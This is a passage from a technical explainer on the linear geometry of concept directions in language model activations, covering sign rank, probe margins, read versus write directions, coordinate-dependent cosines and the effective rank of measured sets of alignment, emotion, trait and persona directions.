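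For example, suppose concepts 3 and 7 are true, s = 2 and ε = 0.5. Probe i's score is 0.5 − (i − 3)²(i − 7)², and multiplying out gives the activation (−440.5, 420, −142, 20, −1). Probe 4 has weights (1, 4, 16, 64, 256) and returns −8.5, while probes 3 and 7 both return 0.5. The same five dimensions would work for a billion concepts. However, this activation is not the sum of the activations for concept 3 alone and concept 7 alone, so the concepts have no write directions even though linear probes can read them.

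### Sign rank

The idea behind this construction comes from research on communication complexity, which studies how much information two parties must exchange to compute something together. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, trace it to a 1985 paper by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. They present a version in which the polynomial crosses zero wherever the numbered list of concepts switches between true and false. If s concepts are true, there are at most 2s switches, so a polynomial of degree 2s can cross zero at all of them.

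Alon, Frankl and Rödl studied sign rank. Suppose a table has one row for each combination of concepts that can occur and one column for each concept, with + for true and − for false. Its sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix of real numbers with that pattern of signs. If probes without constants separate the concepts in d dimensions, their scores form such a matrix, with rank at most d. Conversely, any such matrix of rank d can be factored into activations and weights with d entries each. So the sign rank is the smallest dimension in which these probes can separate the concepts.

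If any set of up to s concepts can be true, linear probes need at least 2s + 1 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues credit this lower bound to *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015). The earlier independence argument proves it. In 2s dimensions, any 2s + 1 weight vectors wᵢ are linearly dependent, so there are multipliers nᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of nᵢwᵢ is zero. Either at most s multipliers are positive or at most s are negative. If the concepts in that smaller group are true and all others are false, every nonzero term nᵢ(wᵢ·h) has the same sign, so the terms can't add up to zero as dependence requires.

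For an arbitrary list of combinations, there may be no practical way to find the minimum dimension. *The phase rank of a matrix* (2021) cites a proof that deciding whether the sign rank is at most k is NP-hard for any k of 3 or more. It also notes that the sign rank is as high as possible only if, for each combination, either it or its exact opposite can occur. So if fewer than half of all combinations can occur, we can always save at least one dimension, but we may not save many more. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff show that very few tables with N rows and N columns have low sign rank. Their count implies that almost all such tables need at least on the order of N/log N dimensions, even though only N of the 2^N combinations occur. So five dimensions are enough for pairs because few concepts are true at once, and a short list of combinations would not have guaranteed such a low dimension.

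### The role of margin

The polynomial probes are always correct in exact arithmetic, but small disturbances can easily flip their answers. The margin measures how much disturbance the probes can tolerate. It is the smallest distance between any score and the threshold when every activation and weight vector is scaled to length one. A disturbance shorter than the margin can't change any answer. In the example with concepts 3 and 7, scaling shrinks the score of probe 7 from 0.5 to about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

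Bangachev and colleagues choose better numbers, spaced evenly between −1 and 1, and prove that for m concepts with s true at a time, the margin is at least (2m)^(−2s) × (2s)^(−1/4). For 1,000 concepts with two true at a time, this guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is still too small for the 16-bit numbers language models usually run on, which carry only two to four significant digits.

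Grivas and colleagues used a related construction in a trained classifier. Their output layer replaces the powers of i with sines and cosines at points around a circle, again with 2s + 1 numbers, and guarantees a region for every combination of up to s labels. It matched the accuracy of an ordinary output layer while using up to 50% fewer trainable parameters. It doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the regions, and the researchers note that most regions are tiny when d is far below the number of labels.

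Even with unlimited dimensions, the margin γ can be at most 1/√s. To see why, take the weight vectors of any s concepts, give each a random plus or minus sign, and add them. The squared length of the sum is s on average, so some choice of signs gives a length of at most √s. Now let the concepts with plus signs be true and all others false. Adding the s scores with the same signs gives at least sγ. This total is also the inner product of a length-one activation with a vector no longer than √s, so it is at most √s, which means γ is at most 1/√s. Bangachev and colleagues lower this bound to about 1/(2√s) when m is much larger than s, and show that it is attainable.

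They also prove that a margin of this order takes s·log(m/s) dimensions, up to a constant factor, so the number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts. Here, the activation for each combination can be any vector. If activations must also be sums of write directions, the number of dimensions rises to roughly s² log m, according to Garg and colleagues.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker lower bound that is easy to compute. With a margin of γ, the activations for different combinations must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere. For a margin of 0.1 and ten true concepts at a time, a million concepts require at least 52 dimensions and a billion require at least 81. However, the bound can be far too low. For 1,000 true concepts out of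 a million, it gives 3,296 dimensions, but the 1/√s argument implies that a margin of 0.1 is impossible in any number of dimensions.

### A test with search engines

Weller and colleagues studied search engines that turn each query and each document into a vector and return the documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with the query vector. This is the same geometric problem as separating concepts with linear probes. The query vector corresponds to the activation, each document vector to a probe's weights, and each yes-or-no concept to whether a given document is relevant.

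In their first experiment, they adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, without using any text, trying to make every possible pair of documents the top two results for some query. This worked for up to about 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 36 in 10 and 120 in 20. They extrapolated the curve to estimate a limit of 250 million documents for 4,096 dimensions.

But the polynomial construction handles every pair of documents in five dimensions, however many documents there are. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training loss, which treats each combination of a query and a document as a separate yes-or-no question. Training then succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. So the curve that Weller and colleagues found seems to reflect their training loss more than any geometric limit.

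Their second experiment tested real search models on short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "who likes apples?". Each question had two correct documents, and the questions covered nearly all pairs of 46 documents. When the models searched only those 46, the best one, using 4,096 dimensions, ranked 54 percent of the correct documents in its top two. With its vectors cut to 32 dimensions, it ranked 6 percent of them there. More dimensions helped this model, but having too few can't explain its errors, since freely adjusted vectors solved the same task in 12 dimensions. Weller and colleagues also fine-tuned another model. Training on similar questions about other things people like barely helped, but after training on the test questions themselves, the model ranked 85.5 percent of the correct documents in its top two with only 32 dimensions.

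## Must independent concept directions be at right angles?

Directions at right angles are always linearly independent, but independent directions can point almost the same way. Researchers often measure the cosine between two concept directions and treat a value near zero as evidence that the model represents the concepts separately. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cosine depends on the layer's coordinates, and the cosine between two concepts' read directions can be very different from the cosine between their write directions.

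### Orthogonal directions are independent

Nonzero directions a₁, …, a_m that are orthogonal to each other are linearly independent. Suppose n₁a₁ + … + n_m a_m = 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with a₁ removes every term except the first, which leaves n₁(a₁·a₁) = 0. Since a₁ is nonzero, n₁ must be zero. The same step shows that every other multiplier is zero.

Directions that are only nearly orthogonal are independent if the cosines between them are small enough. Suppose m directions of length one satisfy n₁a₁ + … + nₘaₘ = 0, and let nᵢ be the multiplier with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of both sides with aᵢ shows that nᵢ equals minus the sum of the other m − 1 terms nⱼ(aⱼ·aᵢ). If every cosine is smaller in absolute value than 1/(m − 1), that sum is smaller in absolute value than nᵢ unless all the multipliers are zero, so the directions are independent.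 Directions whose cosines reach 1/(m − 1) in absolute value can be dependent. For example, three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have cosines of −0.5 and add up to zero.

The limit shrinks quickly as concepts are added. For 1,001 concepts, guaranteeing independence requires cosines below 0.001, while two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Up to 5,120 random directions are still almost surely independent, but any larger set must be dependent, even though nearly every pair is close to orthogonal. Small pairwise cosines therefore can't establish that a large set of directions is independent.

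### The same outputs with different angles

A model's outputs don't determine the coordinates of its final layer. Lee and Kondor consider two models with final layers of the same dimension that give every token the same logit on every input. Let h and h′ be their final activations, and let U and U′ be their output matrices, with one row of weights per token. Then U′h′ = Uh. If the columns of U′ are independent, its pseudoinverse recovers h′:

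h′ = (U′ᵀU′)⁻¹U′ᵀU h, or in short h′ = Mh.

The matrix M is the same for every input. If the columns of U are also independent and the activations span all d dimensions, swapping the two models gives a matrix that maps h′ back to h, so M is invertible. If the output layers include constants, the relation becomes h′ = Mh + t, an invertible affine map. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree.

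If we multiply a model's final activations by any invertible matrix M and its output matrix by M⁻¹, we get a second model with the same outputs. A write direction a becomes Ma, and a probe's weights w become (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which keeps all the probe's scores the same.

The earlier write directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have cosine 0.6, and their exact read directions b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25) have cosine −0.6. If M is the matrix with rows b₁ and b₂, the write directions and the read directions in the new model all lie along the coordinate axes. The cosines between different concepts are then all 0, although the model produces exactly the same text as before. Another choice of M could put the write directions one degree apart, but no choice could make three directions in a plane independent.

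The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should contain the transformed version of each of its members. Otherwise, a concept could be readable in one set of coordinates and unreadable in another. If the family is also a finite-dimensional space of continuous functions, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree-one case. Yao and colleagues point out that a penalty on large weights makes probing depend on the coordinates again, because M changes the lengths of the weight vectors and therefore which probe the penalty favors.

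Lee and Kondor's theorem covers only the final layer. Yao and colleagues show that elsewhere, the changes one can make to vectors without changing the model's function depend on the part of the model. Attention, which moves information between tokens, uses inner products between "query" and "key" vectors. In basic attention, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose preserves these products but can change the cosine between two keys. KeyDiff, a memory-saving method that Yao and colleagues discuss, uses such cosines to choose which stored keys to discard, so it could discard different tokens in two models that otherwise compute the same function. This change does not affect the residual stream, the running activation that each layer adds to, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines measured there.

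Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model. They ask only that researchers show the angles to be stable across training runs before attributing them to anything more general. The same caution applies to effective rank, a count of the directions that carry most of a set's variation. Any invertible change of coordinates preserves exact rank, but generally only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve effective rank.

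### Comparing models without angles

Lee and Kondor compare what probes read in two models without using angles. They call the set of all vectors v with w·v = 0 for every probe's weights w the probe-invisible subspace. Adding one of these vectors to an activation leaves every probe's score the same. If b₁ is the only probe in the example, this subspace is the line through a₂. The activations (3.8, 2.4) and (2, 0) differ by 3a₂, so both score 2.

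They then treat activations that differ only by an invisible vector as the same point. The resulting space, called the probe-visible quotient, has one point for each possible score in this example. Suppose that probes on two models yield the same family of scores on the same inputs, and no nonzero probe scores zero on all of those inputs. Lee and Kondor prove that a unique linear map then matches the two quotients, taking each input's point in one model to its point in the other.

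The quotient is a better description of the visible part than the subspace perpendicular to the invisible one, because that subspace depends on the coordinates. Defining the quotient only requires knowing which activations get the same scores. Aligning the quotients matches only what the probes measure, so it can't transfer a probe for a new concept that varies along a direction invisible to them.

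### Choosing a geometry in which concepts are orthogonal

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use the same freedom to choose what they call a causal inner product, which makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Male/female and English/French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change in both ways at once.

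Each token has a weight vector in the output layer. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is a read direction, because its inner product with the final activation gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". Averaging such differences over many word pairs gives the direction for male to female.

To find a suitable inner product, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random token is French, for instance, should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice but leaves d numbers free. They set these to the simplest values, without claiming a principle for doing so, and get

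⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This is the same as taking the ordinary inner product after "whitening", a change of coordinates that makes the token vectors vary equally in all directions and without correlation. Multiplying a read direction by C⁻¹ also turns it into a write direction for the same concept.

In LLaMA-2-7B, directions were estimated for 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals and language pairs. Most pairs of directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but those for related concepts overlapped. The ordinary inner product gave broadly similar results in this model. In Gemma-2B, however, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings. This fits the warning that training doesn't determine the angles between directions.

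*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence of meaningful structure. It examines this work and a follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which estimated representations of more than 900 concepts arranged in hierarchies, such as "mammal" within "animal". The critique repeated the follow-up's analysis with emotions and with nonsense categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both were also nearly orthogonal, as were concepts computed from a random, untrained output matrix.

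If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, so even made-up categories will show the expected pattern. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in them are still nearly orthogonal, with cosines of about 1/√d, or roughly 0.02 for a layer of about 2,000 dimensions. Cosines therefore need to be clearly smaller than this to be evidence about training.

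The critique's emotion test is less decisive than its random ones. The test assumes that joy and sadness should point in opposite directions, but a text can make both kinds of word more likely, so they may count as separable. The overlaps between related concepts in the original experiment also need a baseline. If the lists for English to French and French to German use the same French words, the vectors for those words enter one average with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. That alone would give a cosine of −0.5 if all the token vectors were orthogonal and equally long. *When Language Representations Interact* reports that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages are largely separable under a causal inner product in three multilingual models, which raises the same question about baselines.

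### What has to be near zero

Interference is small only when the product bᵢ·aⱼ of one concept's read direction and another's write direction is near zero. Changing coordinates doesn't affect this product, because the changes to bᵢ and aⱼ cancel. Park and colleagues similarly derive that a concept's write direction must have zero inner product with the read direction of every concept separable from it.

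The cosine between two write directions is much less constrained. Garg and colleagues construct sets of concepts whose write directions nearly coincide with one another, as do their read directions. Each concept's read direction is nearly orthogonal to its own write direction. Linear probes still recover every concept's value to within a small error if few concepts are active at once, and the number of dimensions needed grows at the same rate as in Garg and colleagues' general capacity theorem.

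The construction starts from nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, …, c_m of length one, plus two more called a* and b*. It then sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

All write directions share a large component along a*, and all read directions share a large component along b*. Since a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ, these shared components contribute almost nothing to bᵢ·aⱼ, which is therefore roughly cᵢ·cⱼ. This product is 1 for a concept's own probe and close to 0 for any other.

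Two concepts in four dimensions are enough to see this exactly. Let the four vectors be the coordinate axes, in the order c₁, c₂, a*, b*, and let λ = 3. Then

- a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0)
- b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3)

The write directions have cosine 9/10, and so do the read directions. The cosine between a₁ and b₁ is only 1/10. If the concepts have values 2 and 3, the activation is (2, 3, 15, 0), and the probes return exactly 2 and 3.

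These are not the only probes that work. All the pairs below recover both values exactly from the same activations:

| Probe for the first concept | Probe for the second concept | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0, 3) | 0.9 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (10, −9, 3, 0)/19 | (−9, 10, 3, 0)/19 | −0.9 |

The last pair comes from the pseudoinverse, so its probes are the shortest possible. So when there are fewer concepts than dimensions, the cosine between two probes can depend as much on the fitting method as on how the layer stores the concepts, even in fixed coordinates.

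Garg and colleagues suggest that this is relevant to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. These networks use separate weights to detect each concept and to write it back, which has led to confusion about which is the concept's "true" direction. On their account, a concept has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back.

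### How limits on length rule this out

The example needs long vectors. All four have length √10, about 3.2, although the values they carry are read at their original scale. The earlier limit on cosines, for reading errors that shrink to zero, is a special case of a theorem by Garg and colleagues that also allows for larger errors. Suppose no read or write direction is longer than γ, and every reading is within ε of the true value when concept values lie between −1 and 1. Testing each concept on its own shows that bᵢ·aᵢ must be at least 1 − ε. Dividing by the two lengths gives

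cosine of aᵢ and bᵢ ≥ (1 − ε)/γ².

So aᵢ has to point at least partly along bᵢ, while any other write direction aⱼ has to be nearly perpendicular to bᵢ. This limits how close aᵢ and aⱼ can be:

cosine of aᵢ and aⱼ ≤ εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴).

The same bound applies to two read directions. If readings are perfect and all read and write directions have length at most 1, each concept's read and write directions must be the same, and the directions of different concepts must be at right angles.

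However, the bound loosens quickly as the allowed lengths or errors grow. With perfect readings, allowing lengths up to 1.1 raises the permitted cosine from 0 to 0.56, and allowing lengths up to 1.5 raises it to 0.90. Keeping the lengths at 1 but allowing an error of 0.1 raises it to 0.55. These are upper limits, so actual directions may be much closer to orthogonal.

The limit on length must apply to both kinds of vector, since doubling aᵢ and halving bᵢ leaves the reading unchanged. Lengths also depend on the coordinates, so we need a reason to prefer one scale. Noise of equal size in every direction would give one, because a longer probe picks up more of it. Uselis and colleagues' theorem that stable probes require orthogonal concept shifts also relies on ordinary distance, which defines the margin that training maximizes.

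### Filters and patterns

As in Marks and Tegmark's imagined dataset, logistic regression tilts away from the write direction when this cancels interference. The size of the tilt depends on how the other concepts and the noise vary. Suppose "about a cat" has write direction (1, 0) and is present in half of all texts. "Happy" has write direction (1, 1), and its value varies independently around zero with a variance of 1, following a bell curve. Each coordinate also has independent bell-curve noise with a variance of 0.25. Within the cat texts, and likewise within the others, the covariance matrix is

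Σ = [1.25, 1; 1, 1.25],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The difference of means is (1, 0), the cat's write direction. With plenty of data and no penalty on the weights, logistic regression instead finds the direction of Σ⁻¹(1, 0), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The two directions are 39 degrees apart.

The second coordinate contains no information about cats. The logistic probe still gives it a large negative weight because it measures the happiness that interferes with the first coordinate. With the best threshold for each, the difference of means classifies 67 percent of texts correctly and the logistic probe 77 percent. The logistic direction approaches the exact read direction, (1, −1), as the noise shrinks to zero, and the write direction, (1, 0), as the noise becomes very large.

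Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they used linear classifiers to decode brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes filters, which extract a signal from the measurements, from patterns, which describe how the signal appears in them. A filter can put a large weight on a sensor that records only noise, so a map of the weights may highlight the wrong part of the brain. In the terms used here, a filter is a read direction and a pattern estimates a write direction.

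Their formula converts the probe's weights into the pattern by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of all the data and dividing by the variance of the probe's scores. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this formula to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder. In the cat example, the covariance matrix of all texts together is [1.5, 1; 1, 1.25]. Multiplying it by the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), gives (0.7, 0). Dividing by the variance of the scores, 0.7, gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

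The conversion still works after a change of coordinates because the covariance matrix changes too. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert read directions into write directions consistently under every invertible linear map without additional structure, which the data provide here. But a pattern, like a difference of means, includes part of the write direction of any other concept correlated with its own. For a probe whose output matches a yes-or-no concept perfectly, the pattern is exactly the difference of means.

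### Removing one concept without changing another

Angles also matter when researchers edit activations. A common edit, directional ablation, removes an activation h's component along a unit vector v, replacing h with h − (v·h)v. If another direction r is orthogonal to v, the edit doesn't change the inner product r·h.

Independence is enough to remove one concept within a layer without changing the others, if the edit uses both the concept's direction and its probe. Subtracting (b₁·h)a₁ from the activation h sets the first concept's value to zero and leaves the other values unchanged, because the other probes have a zero inner product with a₁. For the earlier directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with values 2 and 3, the activation (3.8, 2.4) becomes (1.8, 2.4), which is 3a₂. Ordinary ablation along a₁ gives (0, 2.4) instead. This keeps the second concept's value at 3 but changes the first's to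 −1.8, because it also removes the part of a₂ that lies along a₁.

Later layers can undo this separation, even for orthogonal directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied directions that affect whether a chat model declines a request. They computed one direction as a difference of means and searched for a second orthogonal to it. They ablated each in turn on 128 prompts and tracked the cosine between the activation and the other direction through the layers. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Those layers compute nonlinear functions of their input, so removing the component along one direction can change what they add along the other.

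They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer studied. By penalizing such changes during the search, they found several directions in Gemma 2 2B that barely affected each other and still influenced refusals. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which suggests that they act through partly separate mechanisms. The test assumes that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer. Yao and colleagues warn against assuming this, since layers of equal dimension need not share the same coordinates.

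## Are the concept directions found in trained models independent?

When researchers measure fewer concept directions than a layer has dimensions, the directions are almost certainly linearly independent, unless the fitting method forces a dependence. But they overlap far more than random directions would. In one model with 4,096 dimensions, six perpendicular directions capture almost two thirds of a set of 1,036 concept directions. Some of this overlap comes from the choice of concepts and the texts used to find their directions, so it may not reflect how the model stores the concepts.

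### Rank and effective rank

We can examine a set of m directions by scaling each to length one and stacking them as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how the set spreads over perpendicular directions called modes. The first mode is the direction whose squared inner products with the rows have the largest sum. Each later mode has the largest sum among directions perpendicular to all earlier modes. The sum for mode k is the squared singular value σₖ². These sums add up to m because every row has length one, and the share σₖ²/m is the mode's energy. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

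For the earlier directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the first mode is (0.6, 0.8). The squared inner products with it are 0.36, 1 and 0.64, which total 2. For the perpendicular mode, (−0.8, 0.6), they are 0.64, 0 and 0.36, which total 1. A plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions, so there is no third mode and the rank is 2.

The rank of a set of fitted directions is weak evidence about whether the model's own directions are independent. Suppose a model's write direction for one concept is exactly the sum of the write directions for two others. A researcher estimates all three from a limited number of examples, so each estimate has a small random error. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, these errors almost surely push the third estimate out of the plane of the other two. For the same reason, almost any set of up to d estimates has full rank, even when the underlying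 directions are dependent.

Effective rank is more useful because modes with little energy hardly affect it. The usual version is the participation ratio,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

If r modes have equal energy and the others have none, the result is r. The three directions in the example give 3²/(4 + 1) = 1.8. For directions of length one, the formula simplifies to

m / (1 + (m − 1)q),

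where q is the average squared cosine between two different directions. Effective rank is therefore a summary of pairwise overlap, and reversing a direction doesn't change it. For random directions, q is about 1/d, which provides a baseline.

### A thousand alignment concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted directions for 1,036 contrasts relevant to AI safety and alignment, such as warmth versus coldness. They described each contrast in a sentence or two, and two language models wrote stories about it. Each time, the writing model invented a setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each side, with the same characters and situation. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of each contrast, in five languages and ten genres, or about 2 million in total, for roughly $500.

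They ran the stories through six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens after the first 50. For each contrast, they then took the difference between the means of the two sides as the direction. In all three model families, each direction also picked out at least one passage in real chats or web pages that another language model confirmed as an example.

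At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues measured an effective rank of 10.3 for 1,036 concept directions. The layer has 4,096 dimensions, so the same number of random directions would have an effective rank of 1,036/(1 + 1,035/4,096), or about 827. The measured rank corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.31 between two directions, compared with 0.016 for random ones. Four modes carry half the energy of the concept directions, six carry 64 percent and 46 carry 90 percent. In a random set, it would take more than 400 modes to carry 90 percent.

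The first mode carries 23.8 percent of the energy, about a hundred times as much as the largest mode of a random set. Scherbakov and colleagues call it valence because it separates good concepts, such as earning trust and collaboration, from bad ones, such as breaking trust and sabotage. To check this against outside data, they subtracted the mean activation for one-star product reviews from the mean for five-star reviews. This difference had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept directions. That average is closely aligned with the first mode. The next two modes concern order and authenticity. The first six modes reappear in the Llama and Gemma models.

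The directions for some related concepts nearly coincide. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with the one for care versus harm. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 directions is 0.163.

Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether such neighbors are different by splitting each contrast's stories in half and computing a direction from each half. They estimated the noise in the full direction from the disagreement between the halves, then compared this noise with the distance to the nearest other concept, measuring both by the sine of the angle. For every concept in all three model families, the distance was more than 2.4 times the noise. The two halves typically give directions about 6 degrees apart, while warmth and empathy are 19 degrees apart.

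### How to interpret an effective rank of ten

An effective rank of 10.3 doesn't mean that the directions fit into ten dimensions. Imagine 1,036 directions that all have a cosine of 0.31 with one another. Their effective rank is also about 10.3, yet they are linearly independent, and exact probes for all of them would multiply noise by only about 1.2. The Qwen3-8B set is more concentrated than that, because its last 990 modes share just 10 percent of the energy. If its members were write directions, exact probes for all of them would multiply noise by at least 3 on a root-mean-square average. (The average squared factor equals the average of 1/σₖ².)

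Sampling noise can't account for most of that last 10 percent, because the agreement between halves implies that it makes up only about 0.3 percent of a typical direction's squared length. So the concepts differ in reproducible ways beyond the first 46 modes, although it is unclear how many more dimensions those differences span.

A high effective rank can be a sign of poor estimates. With less data, the same concepts would look more independent, because unrelated errors in the estimated directions pull the cosines between them toward zero. With eight stories per side, two separate estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. If the errors for different concepts were unrelated, the effective rank at that sample size would be around 50.

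The nearest-neighbor test has a different weakness because it compares directions only in pairs. In the earlier three-dimensional example, no two directions were close, yet the set was nearly dependent. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) has a similar problem with concepts that occupy whole subspaces. It splits each activation into one part per concept, assuming that no two subspaces share a direction. The three earlier directions in a plane would meet this condition, but the split would still be ambiguous. A joint test would subtract from each direction its projection onto the span of all the others, then compare the remainder with the noise.

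The test also accounts only for the noise from sampling new stories from the same two writing models. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from one writing model's stories with those from the other's, the median cosine in Qwen3-8B was 0.870, an angle of about 30 degrees, which is larger than the angle between warmth and empathy. The directions for warmth and empathy may rotate together when the writing model changes, which would keep them distinct, but the test doesn't establish this.

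The effective rank also depends on which concepts are chosen. A list that contrasts honesty with deception, care with harm and collaboration with sabotage will have a strong good-versus-bad mode if the model represents that distinction. A list of chemical elements, programming languages and verb tenses might have a much higher effective rank in the same layer. The figure of 10.3 describes this list of concepts as measured with these stories, so it can't be used to estimate how many concepts the layer holds.

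A few oversized coordinates could also lower the effective rank. This seems unlikely to be the main cause here, since the participation ratio of a single direction's entries is typically in the hundreds.

### Emotions, traits and characters

Other sets of directions are similarly concentrated. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used 205,200 short stories to extract directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two largest components of these directions carried about 27 and 14 percent of the variation. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories and found 26.7 and 13.4 percent. In a layer of 4,608 dimensions, these two shares alone limit the effective rank to about 11, compared with about 164 for random directions.

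The first emotion component again separates positive from negative emotions. In Hollowell's replication, it correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 in six Gemma 2 models, so the pattern doesn't depend on one model size or on instruction tuning.

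These studies subtract the average over all emotions from each emotion's mean activation. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that this can exaggerate the positive–negative axis. Most of the other emotions are negative, so the direction from their average to "calm" mostly points toward "positive". Contrasting "calm" directly with "anxious" would give a more specific direction.

The stories may also produce some of the structure. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) replaced the language model's activations with averages of static word vectors, which ignore context. These averages were enough to identify a story's emotion, even on new topics and when the story never named the emotion, because sad stories use different words from happy ones. Hollowell likewise found much of the emotion geometry in Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. Scherbakov and colleagues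 tested their own directions by replacing the 60 most distinctive words for ten contrasts. Eight of the resulting directions kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals, so a few distinctive words don't explain most of these directions, though broader differences in vocabulary still might.

Directions for personality traits are even more concentrated in a few dimensions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write responses at both ends of 385 scales, such as joyful to miserable. Two components, which they interpret as social warmth and intellectual competence, accounted for 59 percent of the variation. The correlations between trait directions largely matched those in human ratings of fictional characters (r = 0.77), which means that much of the overlap reflects which traits people think go together.

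*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) measured directions for characters that a model can play, such as a ghost, a tutor or a consultant. Only 4 to 19 components explained 70 percent of the variation among these directions. But across a sample of ordinary chat responses, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations, so the layers also vary in many ways that the character directions don't cover.

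| Set of directions | Number | Dimensions | Energy or variation in the largest modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment concepts (Scherbakov and colleagues) | 1,036 | 4,096 | 64% in 6 |
| Emotions (Hollowell) | 171 | 4,608 | 40% in 2 |
| Personality traits (Geng and colleagues) | 385 | 3,584 | 59% in 2 |
| Characters (Lu and colleagues) | 377–463 | 4,608–8,192 | 70% in 4 to 19 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Scherbakov and colleagues did not subtract the average direction before computing their modes.

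### Opposites, exclusive values and composites

Some concept directions are linearly dependent because of what the concepts mean. If one probe is fitted for "honest" and another for "dishonest" on the same examples with the labels swapped, the second probe's weights are minus the first's. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid this by treating each contrast as a single direction. Counting both sides of their 1,036 contrasts would give 2,072 directions with a rank of at most 1,036.

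The directions for two concepts can have a strongly negative cosine even when the concepts are only loosely opposed. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.714 between "calm" and "careless", which it does not pair as opposites, and 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable". The paper attributes these values to stereotypes in the model's training text. Among the seven traits in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (openness to correction) tend to have positive cosines with each other and negative ones with sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence.

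Values that exclude each other can create an exact dependence. Suppose every text is in exactly one of v languages, and a researcher computes each language's direction as the mean activation for that language minus the mean for all other texts. If language i makes up a share pᵢ of the texts and has mean activation μᵢ, and the overall mean is μ, its direction is

(μᵢ − μ)/(1 − pᵢ).

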